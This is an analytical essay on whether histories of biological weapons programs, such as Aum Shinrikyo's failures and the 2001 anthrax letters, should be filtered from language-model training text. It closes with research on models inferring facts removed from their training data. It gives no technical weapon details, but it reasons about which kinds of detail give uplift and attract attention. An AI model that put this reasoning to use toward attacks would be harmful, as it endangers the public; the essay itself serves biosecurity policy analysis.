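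Officials have deliberately used the same distinction. In November 2001 American-led forces searching a cave in Afghanistan found a report with details about federal buildings, published by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office responded by keeping certain reports off the internet, 15 of them by October 2004, but it still listed and released more than 99% of the roughly 1,400 documents it published each year. FCW's *GAO policy reflects security concerns* (2004) notes that some researchers questioned the policy. The discovery shows that public documents reach hostile readers, but it doesn't show that this report helped them.

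Someone who obtained several thousand technical reports would still have to decide which were relevant, out of date or later proved wrong, and a beginner has no good way to do that. Each report also covers only part of a large program, and its author assumed that colleagues knew the rest.

A well-known history of Nixon's decision is easy to find in libraries, in shops and by searching, and a general reader can follow it without other documents. Other books, articles and encyclopedia entries repeat most of what it contains. Removing it from the training data would hardly change a model's answers about the decision, so the argument from public availability is strong here. The argument is also hardly needed, because the book contains so little that would help someone make a weapon.

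Few people know that an obscure technical report in an archive exists, and fewer can interpret it or relate it to the rest of the program's work. Calling it public ignores almost all the work a reader would have to do to use it. A model that had learned its contents could spare a user at least the search. It is doubtful that a model would learn them, since models recall rarely repeated facts poorly, but the report's availability doesn't settle that question. The argument from availability is weakest for obscure technical documents like this one, whose inclusion in training text most needs defending.

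Even Aftergood didn't treat public availability as sufficient reason to republish a record. He wrote that the Federation does not publish detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons, although such records are in the public domain.

He made a stronger version of the argument in Secrecy News' *Do Declassified Bioweapon Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002). He pointed out that the technologies of weapons production overlap with those of medicine and industry, so attempts to restrict information about them could be futile. On this view, even if the government locked up every old report, a trained person could still learn much of the same science from ordinary publications. This seriously limits what withdrawal or filtering can achieve against experts. But an ordinary publication doesn't identify which parts of a large field matter for a weapon. A report from a weapons program may do so, and that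 selection can be more useful to a less expert reader than any single fact.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Withdrawal also came very late, since people who had bought the reports before January 2002 still owned them and could copy them. Much less sensitive material has also been difficult to withdraw. When a defence agency deleted a collection of studies from its website, an earlier version of the page survived in a web archive, and the Federation of American Scientists reposted some of the studies.

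Governments can recall published material more easily when they know who holds the copies. In October 2001 the Government Printing Office asked certain libraries to withdraw and destroy a disc about water resources, according to a statement reproduced by Politech (2002), a mailing list. It could write to those libraries because it had supplied them, but there was no list of everyone who had photocopied a technical report.

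Recalling public records can make things worse by drawing attention to them. JURIST's *Thousands of public records wrongly reclassified* (2006) reports that the head of the Information Security Oversight Office and the national archivist conceded that the Archives withdrawals might have "exacerbated any possible damage to national security" by signalling which records were sensitive.

Gerald Epstein, then at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, had already offered a reply in a 2001 article. He accepted that a sophisticated adversary with enough time and money would probably succeed whatever the government did. But he wrote that not everyone who considers making biological weapons "will be sophisticated, patient, or rich", and he thought that making any attempt harder and more visible could be valuable, particularly for people with less ability or commitment. Epstein was writing about access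 to pathogens and current research, but his reasoning also applies to old reports, because a person who has to request a document from an official may give up or attract notice by asking.

The benefit of withdrawing the reports depends on who would be deterred by the extra effort of finding them. A complete beginner might abandon the search early, but the difficulties at Stepnogorsk suggest that such a person would get little from the reports anyway. An expert could use more of them, but could also find them or work out much of their content from other sources. The extra effort therefore matters most for people with some training but limited patience. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so the benefit is real in principle but very hard to measure.

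A pretraining filter avoids some of these problems. A developer applies it before releasing a model, when there are no copies of it to recall, and historians can still consult the original report. But a filtered model can still be given the text through retrieval, and older open-weight models may already have learned from it.

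## What accounts of failure teach: Aum Shinrikyo

The old American reports describe work that succeeded well enough for the Army to stockpile the results. Aum Shinrikyo harmed nobody with its biological weapons, so the literature on that program is almost entirely about failure. Accounts of failure are not necessarily safe training text for a language model, though. Engineers study failures closely, and a good enough explanation of why one group failed could help the next group avoid the same mistake.

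### A rich movement with its own scientists

Shoko Asahara, a legally blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. Its teachings combined Buddhism, Hinduism and an obsession with the apocalypse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara claimed divine authority and wanted to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the Japanese government. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that his followers killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks.

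Few groups with such aims have had comparable means. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff study for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put Aum's membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide, with about three times as many members in Russia as in Japan, and its assets at more than $1 billion. Aum recruited scientists and technical experts to develop weapons, and it had infiltrated the Japanese police and armed forces. Its following was still smaller than Asahara wanted. In *Globally Aum*, Reader considers that disappointment a significant factor in the group's turn to violence.

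The group's ambitions far exceeded its abilities. Besides chemical and biological weapons, it pursued nuclear weapons, space-based lasers and earthquake generators. Scheu and Bleek call some of these efforts farcical in *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*.

### Two programs with different results

In *CNS Issue Brief*, Bleek describes Aum's biological program as the most extensive known outside a government. The program failed repeatedly and hurt no one because the group bungled it so badly.

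Aum's chemical program killed eight people and injured 140 in June 1994, when members released sarin, a man-made nerve agent, in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto. These figures come from the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, which takes them from trial records. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin in five train cars on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour.

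Even the death toll in Tokyo varies between accounts. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) reports that about a dozen people died that day. The toll had reached 13 by the end of 1996, and a fourteenth victim, bedridden with brain damage since the attack, died in March 2020. The Japanese agency still gives 13 on its anniversary page, while Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives 14. Training data that includes all these pages will contain three different tolls, each correct for a different date.

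A more serious confusion arises when writers merge the two programs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, opens its discussion of bioterrorism with the sarin attack and then warns that similar groups with AI could do far worse. The habit goes back at least to the aftermath of the subway attack, when The Spokesman-Review reported on a Senate hearing where an Army expert said a biological attack could come without warning.

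Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), by Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, treats Aum's chemical and biological weapons programs together. Bucci wrote that nobody should assume only states can make deadly chemical and biological weapons: "These guys did it, and so can others." Aum killed people in the subway with sarin, a chemical weapon, but its biological weapons failed, so the subway deaths don't show that others would succeed with biological weapons.

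### What each inquiry could establish

The Senate staff reported in October 1995, seven months after the subway attack. They had spoken to current and former Aum members and subpoenaed documents, so they could describe the group's money, recruitment and procurement in some detail. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* opened with the group's search for technology in the United States, weapons in Russia and uranium ore in Australia.

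The staff acknowledged that most of the trials were unfinished, that little of the evidence had circulated outside Japan, and that, as far as they knew, no American official had questioned a defendant. They also concealed some sources and sealed the most sensitive documents, so outsiders can't check everything they wrote. They credited Aum with several biological agents but could say only that it "may have actually attempted" a release in Tokyo.

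Medical and microbiological papers followed. Doctors can document what happened to victims, and some survivors of the subway attack still had aftereffects 25 years later. But this medical evidence is about sarin, because the biological program produced no patients. Microbiologists can test a preserved sample for an organism, which can help confirm that a release took place. Neither kind of paper can establish who ordered an attack, what they expected from it or how the group's members worked together.

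*Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) examined each allegation and concluded that every biological effort had either failed or never existed. Milton Leitenberg, who later co-wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, also documented how misinformation about the group had spread from one account to the next. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Senate staff's list of agents, and he had four more years of evidence than they did.

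In 2011 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the fullest study based on interviews. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which included specialists in terrorism and the life sciences. According to CNAS (2011), the team spent several years on the project and interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders, some of them in prison.

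Danzig's team could therefore ask former leaders what they had been trying to do, which the Senate staff could not. But these witnesses were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier. A prisoner has reasons to play down his own part or blame the leader, and someone who failed at a technical task may not know why he failed. Researchers can compare witnesses' accounts with one another and with physical evidence, but this can't fill every gap. Japan executed Asahara and 12 other senior members in 2018, so researchers can no longer question many of the people who knew most.

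Much of what circulates about Aum has a far weaker basis than any of these studies. Scheu and Bleek traced a story about one of the group's purchases that dozens of sources appear to support. They found one solid source, a book, and two others that mentioned the purchase without adding anything. Only about a third of the remaining sources cited any of these three. The rest cited works that had no solid source. Scheu and Bleek call this a citation echo chamber and suspect such chambers are common.

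Models recall often-repeated claims best, so a model can memorize a poorly sourced story when many sources repeat it from one another. A keyword filter could make this worse by removing articles that correct the story while leaving the story itself in the training text. To refute an allegation about a biological agent, a scholar has to discuss the agent, so a corrective article may contain more alarming words than the news stories it corrects.

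### Why a rich group failed

One broad explanation for Aum's failure with biological weapons is secrecy, which limits what members of a hidden group can learn from each other. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) summarises a study of five groups, including Aum. The study divides a group's learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing information. The more widely a group distributes information, the more likely its members are to interpret it correctly.

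Weak expertise is another possible explanation for Aum's failure. Aum had trained scientists, but a degree doesn't guarantee experience with a particular task, and much of that experience is tacit knowledge. Poor management and the leaders' choices are harder to separate, since one man made so many of the decisions. Followers who believe their leader has divine authority are unlikely to tell him that a project isn't working. Aum also divided its effort among too many projects, some of them absurd. Bucci attributes the outcome to luck and "strange internal dynamics", a description that covers most of these explanations.

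Nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Bad management may have harmed both the chemical and biological programs, but it can't by itself explain why the sarin attacks killed people and the biological attacks didn't, because both programs had the same leader, the same secrecy and much the same staff. Either the biological task was harder or the group was less suited to it, and probably both were true.

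### Reassurance or instruction

Many people find this history reassuring because a movement with great wealth, trained scientists and years to work hurt nobody with biological weapons, and a small cell or a lone amateur should have even less chance of success. Someone tempted by such weapons might read about Aum and give up. Officials might decide to prepare mainly for likelier attacks. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that most terrorism experts, including those at the FBI, expected terrorists to stick to explosives, which were easier to use and killed more people. Many of them thought that attacks with germs or chemicals would be small and low-tech.

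The evidence that this history can correct officials' estimates is stronger than the evidence that it deters attackers. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum and that the lack of consequences for its earlier actions emboldened it. Its members experienced the failures firsthand and still went on to kill people with sarin. Readers who have not yet invested anything in such a project may be easier to discourage, but this is a guess.

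Other people worry that a successor could learn from Aum's mistakes. Bleek suggests that failed attacks may be harbingers of more successful ones. Danzig and his co-authors compare the world's dealings with such groups to Russian roulette, in which "some chambers are loaded". Both warnings are about what groups may do next, whether or not anyone has read a history of Aum. To connect them with training data takes a further argument:

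1. A difficult project offers many ways to go wrong, and each mistake costs time to discover.
2. Investigators who can question the participants and test the evidence may identify the mistake that mattered.
3. If they publish it, a successor can avoid that mistake without having to make it first.
4. So a study of failure can give uplift even though the program it describes never worked.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the amount of uplift depends on how specific the explanation is. Reading that a restaurant's soufflé collapsed teaches someone only that soufflés are difficult, but reading exactly what the cook did wrong, and what to do instead, may help them bake a better one. Even a precise diagnosis may not be enough, since it may be mistaken or leave other faults undiscovered, and the reader still needs the skill to do the work.

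RAND's researchers found that terrorist groups learn partly by watching other groups, which gives the worry some support. They also list limiting a group's access to information as one way to stop it learning. But watching an ally at work is very different from reading about a Japanese sect, and RAND was advising police and intelligence agencies rather than publishers.

Which view is right depends mainly on the kind of statement. Statements about outcomes and resources, such as the group's wealth, its recruitment of scientists and the absence of victims, support the reassuring view and give a weapon-maker nothing to act on. They can also help protect the public. Aum's main successor, Aleph, was gaining more than 100 members a year in 2020, many of them young, according to the Japanese agency. Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the subway attack, told reporters in March 2026 that she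 wanted to warn people who didn't know about it.

Broad statements about organisation also help officials far more than attackers. A successor group that read how secrecy and an erratic leader hurt Aum would find it hard to correct either problem, because a group wanted by the police can't easily give up secrecy, and a leader who claims divine authority is unlikely to take advice about leadership.

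Accounts of missed warnings could help both police and attackers. A dealer who sold equipment to Aum alerted the police, who did not follow up. An American law enforcement official told the Senate staff that the group "weren't on our radar screen". Based on this pattern, Bleek recommends responding firmly to modest offences so that worse ones become less likely. An attacker could use the same accounts to learn what arouses suspicion, but that risk seems small because the details are thirty years old and police practice has changed since.

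The worry that accounts of a failed program could instruct readers comes almost entirely from statements that identify a technical fault or say how to correct it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, propose weighing how much new information would help good actors against how much it would help bad ones. By that standard, technical faults are the worst kind of detail to publish about a failed program. Historians and officials need to know that the effort failed and roughly why, but they usually don't need the laboratory explanation. People who work on detection or medical defence may need it, but can get it through restricted channels.

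"Accounts of failure" is too broad a category to filter on, because only the pages on laboratory work give reason to worry that the text could serve as instructions.

### Attempts since 2001

Later terrorists have also killed few people with unconventional weapons. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that the blasts, not the chlorine, caused all the deaths. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, yet its chemical weapons remained crude. Police in Britain, Germany and India broke up ricin plots in 2003, 2018 and 2025 before any of the plotters had used the poison. By comparison, one gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

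Like the subway attack, the attacks in Iraq and Syria were chemical, so they provide little evidence about how difficult biological weapons are. They are better evidence about which weapons terrorists choose. Most attackers seem to know that guns, vehicles and explosives need less skill and kill more reliably.

Some people who emphasise this poor record expect AI to change it. They argue that a lack of expertise held terrorists back, that many terrorists are well educated, and that AI can now supply much of that expertise. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that their AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them a pathogen. A month earlier Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University had published interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

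Neither finding shows a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon. The Stanford scientists had training and laboratories that militants lack, and Boko Haram used AI for kinds of attack it already carried out. Aum's history is another reason for caution, because a language model might have made up for some of the group's weak expertise, but it is harder to see how it would have improved Asahara's management. But a group that can get expert advice from software may need fewer people, and a smaller group has fewer secrets to keep from its own members. We can't tell from the historical record which effect would be larger, because until very recently every group in it worked without such software.

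### Too few cases, some of them secret

Bleek counts Aum's attempt and the anthrax letters of 2001 as the only two known attempts outside governments to make and release biological weapons of the kind Aum wanted. Under a looser definition, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, estimates in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Researchers who study cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures, she says, but with so few biological attacks it is hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

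A run of failures proves little about the chance of success. If ten groups each had an independent one-in-four chance of success, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Even ten failures and no successes would therefore not quite rule out a chance of success that most people would find alarming, and we have far less evidence than that about groups like Aum.

Lack of motive also makes the extreme rarity of biological attacks weak evidence about how hard they would be. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and most people with the skill evidently have no wish to use it for an attack.

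The public also sees only some of the cases. A group that tries and quietly gives up may leave no trace, which would make attempts in general look more successful than they are. But governments may keep secret the advanced plots they stop, which would make terrorists look less capable than they are. AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic has said that it has only a limited understanding of the people who might attempt an attack, partly because access to information is restricted.

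Scheu and Bleek ask how much of an outlier Aum was, and say that reasonable people disagree. If Aum was unusual mainly for its wealth and scientists, its failure is reassuring about the many groups that have neither. But if it was unusual mainly for its dysfunction, a poorer but better-run group could get further, and Aum's failure is weak evidence of how far.

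## Whether accounts prompt imitation: the 2001 anthrax letters

Unlike Aum's biological attacks, the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed people, and they received enormous publicity. That publicity raises the worry that a reader who learns nothing technical from a story might still get the idea of doing something similar.

### The letters and the investigation

Two letters postmarked 18 September 2001 went to the New York Post and NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. People also contracted anthrax at the publisher American Media in Florida and at the New York offices of CBS and ABC, though according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthrax Letters*, FBI investigators don't believe anyone sent letters there.

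The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, according to the Justice Department (2010). The Council on Foreign Relations counts one more infection and says eleven of the infected worked for the postal service. Two postal workers, Joseph Curseen Jr. and Thomas Morris, were among the dead. Two sorting centres, in Washington and New Jersey, stayed closed for years during decontamination, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service.

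The investigation lasted nine years and included more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. Investigators first tried to build a case against Steven Hatfill, a biowarfare expert, but gave it up and settled on Bruce Ivins, a biologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former Camp Detrick. Ivins died in an apparent suicide in July 2008. Prosecutors would probably have charged him with using a weapon of mass destruction if he had lived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, finding that he "acted alone".

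Ivins had denied involvement, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that his family and some friends still insisted he was innocent. Because he died before a trial, no judge or jury weighed the evidence. Historians have to rely on the investigators' summary of the evidence and outside reviews of part of it.

The FBI itself requested the best known of these reviews. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, spent 18 months reviewing the laboratory science and reported in February 2011. It found the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011), and could not rule out other sources for the anthrax. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (KUNC, *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case*, 2011).

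The Justice Department (2011) replied that the committee had examined only the newer scientific methods and not the evidence from ordinary police work. It added that the FBI had always maintained that the whole investigation, not the science alone, identified Ivins. This reply is fair but limited, because the police evidence was never tested at trial, where it normally would have been.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, found more specific weaknesses. Its report *Anthrax* (2014) focuses on the genetic tests that four contractors developed for the FBI. The tests were generally sound, but the contractors followed no common standard, and one of them left out a key check. The FBI had no rigorous controls on how it gathered samples for comparison, and it did not state how uncertain its results were. GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.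 According to the Associated Press' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014), the findings added to a continuing debate among experts, including many of Ivins's former co-workers, over whether he could have made and mailed the letters.

An accurate account therefore has to say that the FBI concluded Ivins was responsible, and that the scientific evidence fits this conclusion without proving it. News stories about the closing of the case far outnumber reviews of the science, so a model may well learn the conclusion without the doubts.

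### A specialist's knowledge

On the FBI's account, the sender got his access and knowledge from his job, not from histories or memoirs. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) describes Ivins as having the access and knowledge that the plot required. He would have had both even if libraries had held no books about biological weapons.

The FBI may have been wrong about Ivins, but that would do little to strengthen the case against historical accounts. His former colleagues doubted that even an experienced biodefence scientist could have carried out the attacks. If they were right, an amateur relying on historical accounts is even less likely to have done so.

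Writers on AI nevertheless cite the letters as a precedent for attacks by amateurs. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, presents them as the historical parallel to AI-enabled biological attacks and warns that people with less specialised knowledge could carry out similar ones. But Chin also stresses the sender's expertise and sophisticated equipment, so the letters are evidence of what a specialist could do in 2001. The claim about less specialised people rests on a forecast about AI-driven biotechnology. That forecast may be right, but this case does not support it.

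The Justice Department's 2011 reply illustrates how little technical content an informative account needs. It gives the committee's main finding, the FBI's answer and the size of the investigation, including the 26,000 e-mails that agents reviewed, in about a page and without describing the material in the letters.

### Attention hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways that true information can lead to harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. An *attention hazard* is the risk that discussing a danger draws a malicious person's interest to it, even when everything in the discussion is already public.

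Bostrom argues that somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, most of them not worth pursuing. When officials publicly concentrate their fears on one method, they shorten the search, because their warnings may suggest that the method is promising even if they don't explain how to use it.

The distinction matters for filtering because removing the technical pages from a history doesn't stop it from drawing attention to the subject, which its title alone may do. Bostrom thinks further discussion can do harm even when an idea is already public, because it makes the idea more prominent.

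He also says he is not trying to establish how common or serious these harms are. Naming and defining a risk does not show how large it is, so the argument has to rest on the historical examples.

Lewis and colleagues, who apply Bostrom's typology to biotechnology, give Japan and al-Qaeda as examples of the hazard of drawing attention to biological weapons. When governments publicly renounced these weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that the Western powers thought them useful and developed its own. Because the text that drew Japan's attention was a promise not to use the weapons, a model developer trying to eliminate this hazard would have to remove even such promises from the training text. Nixon's renunciation could also have drawn interest to biological weapons, although he hoped it would discourage it.

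### Copying the envelope

The anthrax letters had imitators. Hoaxers had made biological threats before, and in the 1990s emergency crews often evacuated courthouses after somebody claimed to have released an agent inside. After the letters, hoaxers began sending harmless white powder, which responders had to test. The FBI agent Donald Alway said in Slate's *White Powder Hoaxes* (2012) that the practice spread "because of the copycat factor". The article puts the number of incidents at 50,000 within a year.

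By 20 December 2001 prosecutors had charged about 40 people. The cases that the FBI (2001) listed in a public warning that day mostly involved grudges and bad jokes. One man allegedly sent baby powder to the City of Long Beach with a note explaining that it was a joke. Another allegedly wrote "anthrax" on the envelope of his mother's birthday card. A former fire captain allegedly threatened his ex-wife's lawyer, and a man who had trouble getting his disability payments allegedly said he would return to the Social Security office with a bowl of anthrax. One letter to a Home Depot store led to an evacuation and more than a million dollars in lost revenue. Nothing in the list suggests that any of these people had tried to obtain anthrax.

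Hoaxers copied the parts of the attack that anyone could see on television, namely an envelope, some powder and a frightening word. Publicity can evidently spread an easy hoax very quickly, but it may not spread serious attempts to kill in the same way. Bleek's short list of known attempts contains no imitator of the letters, though this is weak reassurance because abandoned attempts seldom come to light.

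The figure of 50,000 also overstates the amount of copying. Many calls came from worried people who had found powder on a countertop or in a mailroom, and ABC News' *White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money* reported that seven years after the letters there was still no official count. Even professionals could be nervous. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described a senior Department of Homeland Security official, responsible for collecting intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, who received a package of white powder and a dead fish at home and brought it to work for inspection. Emergency crews sealed the office, but the contents were harmless.

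More importantly for training data, the hoaxers of 2001 were copying that week's news, not a history. Hoaxes continued for years afterward. Postal inspectors responded to 2,893 incidents in one year late in the decade, many of them involving white powder, and the FBI was looking for whoever had mailed about 150 letters at the end of 2008. But new hoaxes also made the news, so it is hard to say that books and official inquiries about the original attack kept the hoaxes going.

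### The al-Qaeda memorandum

On 15 April 1999, more than two years before the anthrax letters, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal recovered the memorandum from an al-Qaeda computer after the fall of the Taliban. Peter Bergen's book *The Osama bin Laden I Know* quotes it in an excerpt reproduced on the website 911plus. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the West had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He had noticed Western officials and commentators repeatedly worrying that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

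This is much better evidence of attention hazard than the hoaxes. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, he had the means to pursue the idea, and he described almost exactly the process that Bostrom set out twelve years later. Lewis and colleagues go further, stating that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its program. They cite a 2002 New Yorker article, which may draw on the same group of documents and sources.

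This evidence calls for caution because the published excerpt is only a few translated sentences in which one man explains where an interest came from, and he may have been trying to persuade Atef that the project would be cheap. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which al-Qaeda's leaders regarded as an obligation years before 2001 and Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. Both accounts could be true, since the Western warnings could have come before the ambition or directed it toward biological weapons. But leaders who felt obliged to acquire weapons of mass destruction would probably have soon thought of biological ones even without the warnings.

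The memorandum is also weak evidence that historical accounts in particular prompt imitation, because al-Zawahiri was responding to warnings that the weapons were easy to make, not to a history of an old program. The five years at Stepnogorsk and Aum's long run of failures suggest that those warnings were badly misleading. An accurate history of Aum would have made the weapons look much less attractive than the warnings did. Bostrom restricts information hazards to true information, so a false claim that the weapons are easy to make falls outside his definition.

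Attention did not give al-Qaeda the skill, either. No biological attack by the group has come to light.

### The argument for filtering

Someone who wants to remove historical accounts because of attention hazard needs an argument like this:

1. A person who might attempt a biological attack does not yet have the idea.
2. A historical account supplies it.
3. A language model spreads the idea further than books and films already do.
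4. Removing the account from the training text prevents this.

How sound the premises are depends on whether the case is famous, like the anthrax letters, or obscure, like a bungled plot recorded in only one court file.

Almost everyone who might attempt a biological attack today must already know that such attacks are possible. Al-Zawahiri's memorandum is the best support for the first premise, because it suggests that the leaders of a capable militant group had overlooked these weapons until outsiders talked about them. But he wrote it before the anthrax letters made the subject front-page news. The obscure plot fits the premise better, because a reader might know about biological weapons in general and never have thought of that particular target or motive.

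Whether an account gives a reader the idea of an attack depends partly on how its author tells the story. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can stir psychological processes that dry prose does not, so a thriller-like retelling may be riskier than an audit report with the same facts. Most accounts of the letters also report a nine-year manhunt and the suspect's death, which might put a reader off, although there is little evidence that such stories deter anyone. But according to HeraldNet's *FBI formally closes protracted anthrax case*, FBI documents portray Ivins as a scientist whose career was close to failure when the letters went out, and whose work the government then treated as newly important and even honoured. A resentful specialist could find encouragement in that. This is more worrying than anything a beginner might learn, because the specialist would already have the skills.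 Laboratory directors, however, need to know the same story to watch for the next case.

An account of an obscure plot gives a would-be imitator very little if it reports only that somebody tried and was caught. If the plot involved an unusual and workable idea, a developer would need to remove only the passage that explains it.

The third premise fits chatbots less well than mass media, because a film or a headline reaches people who were not looking for it, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. A user who asks about the anthrax letters has already heard of them. The exception is a user who vaguely wants to hurt people and asks for suggestions. A model that answered would be doing the search that Bostrom describes, which no book does on request. However, it would tend to suggest famous examples, which models recall best and which the user could have named unaided.

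A developer could easily delete the few pages about an obscure plot, but there is little danger of a model repeating them. The anthrax letters, however, appear in public health advice, rules for mailrooms, novels, tributes to the postal workers who died and papers on AI risk such as Chin's. Deleting only the histories would leave the idea in the training text many thousands of times, so the developer would have to delete the whole subject. Even then, users could still learn the idea from television.

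Suppressing information can also draw attention to it, as may have happened when agencies withdrew records from the National Archives. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A pretraining filter is less likely to attract notice, because users can't see what was left out of the training data. But a developer who published a blocklist of historical cases would reveal which ones it thought most likely to inspire imitation.

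The argument is strongest for cases between these extremes, which appear on enough pages for a model to learn them but are unknown to the people who might act on them. Some such cases probably exist, and how much they matter depends on who those people are. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few sophisticated adversaries will think of an easy idea themselves, but that most of a large number of unsophisticated ones may never think of it alone. In the cases recorded so far, unsophisticated people who got the idea from the anthrax letters sent baby powder. Specialists like Ivins don't need a book to think of it. That leaves organisations like al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, which had the money to recruit specialists and, by al-Zawahiri's account, no earlier interest in these weapons. He said public warnings had interested him in them, and a filter on histories would not have removed those warnings.

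## What a language model adds to historical text

A reader of books about biological weapons has to find the relevant passage, understand it and work out what it implies. Someone who asks a language model can skip much of that work. A history that is harmless in print might therefore be more useful to a weapon-maker once a model has been trained on it.

### Recalling, explaining, combining and answering

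The simplest thing a model can do with a historical account is recall facts from it, such as the date Nixon renounced biological weapons, 25 November 1969. A reader could find that date in a history of the program in a minute, so recall saves time without adding information. The book is also more reliable, because a model that has learned a date imperfectly may give a wrong one in the same confident wording.

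A model can also explain historical text, such as by telling a student why Nixon's 1969 decision memorandum retired the term "chemical and biological warfare". Explanation helps beginners more than experts, and it helps most with documents that specialists wrote for one another. Historians usually write for a wider audience, so their books need less explanation.

Combining facts from separate accounts is a more ambitious task. Histories of the American program mention Camp Detrick, and accounts of the anthrax letters mention Fort Detrick. Anyone who knows that these are the same place can conclude that the FBI's suspect worked where the United States had once developed biological weapons. A person could notice this connection after reading both kinds of account, but a model learns from more accounts than anyone could read.

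Finally, a model can answer a reader's follow-up questions, which a book cannot. A reader puzzled by the Soviet cover-up can ask why Gorbachev didn't admit to the program, object to the answer, and ask again. In a laboratory, this would be the closest a model comes to the help the visiting team gave the staff at Stepnogorsk, although the visitors could also watch the staff work and demonstrate techniques.

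Compared with a person who owns the same books, a language model's user gains little from the model's recall and somewhat more from its explanations. The larger gains could come from the model combining facts and answering follow-up questions. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told the publication Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving synthesised information and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

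Useful answers to a practical laboratory question depend mainly on biology, which a model learns from textbooks and research papers. A model could help someone whose experiment had failed without ever having encountered a history of Biopreparat, but not if it knew only such histories. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, suggested to Transformer that the microbiology of infectious diseases be left out of training data altogether. His proposal fits this dependence on biology better than filtering histories would. The case for filtering histories therefore depends more on whether a model can combine their contents into something that none of them states.

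### Facts that no document states

The best-known experiments on this do not involve weapons. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model could use hints in the remaining documents to work out a fact that a developer had removed from its training text. They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. It is inductive because the model has to find a pattern across many examples, and out of context because none of those examples is in the prompt.

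In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and a place identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second distance gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which point is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer. They also added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them exactly to figures memorised in pretraining. There were about 5,000 statements for each of the five hidden cities.

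The team then asked the model to name the cities, without showing it any distances or letting it write out its reasoning. It was right 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about the food people eat in the hidden city. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries.

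Models also inferred simple arithmetic rules from pairs of numbers, and the bias of a coin from individual flips. They did poorly when the examples mixed two unlabelled rules, though still better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better, but the team warned that two models were too few to establish that larger models are better at this.

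Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety. The training sets in their experiments contained thousands of uniform statements about a handful of hidden facts, while ordinary pretraining text is varied and mostly irrelevant to any one fact. They added that this variety might also help models make the inferences.

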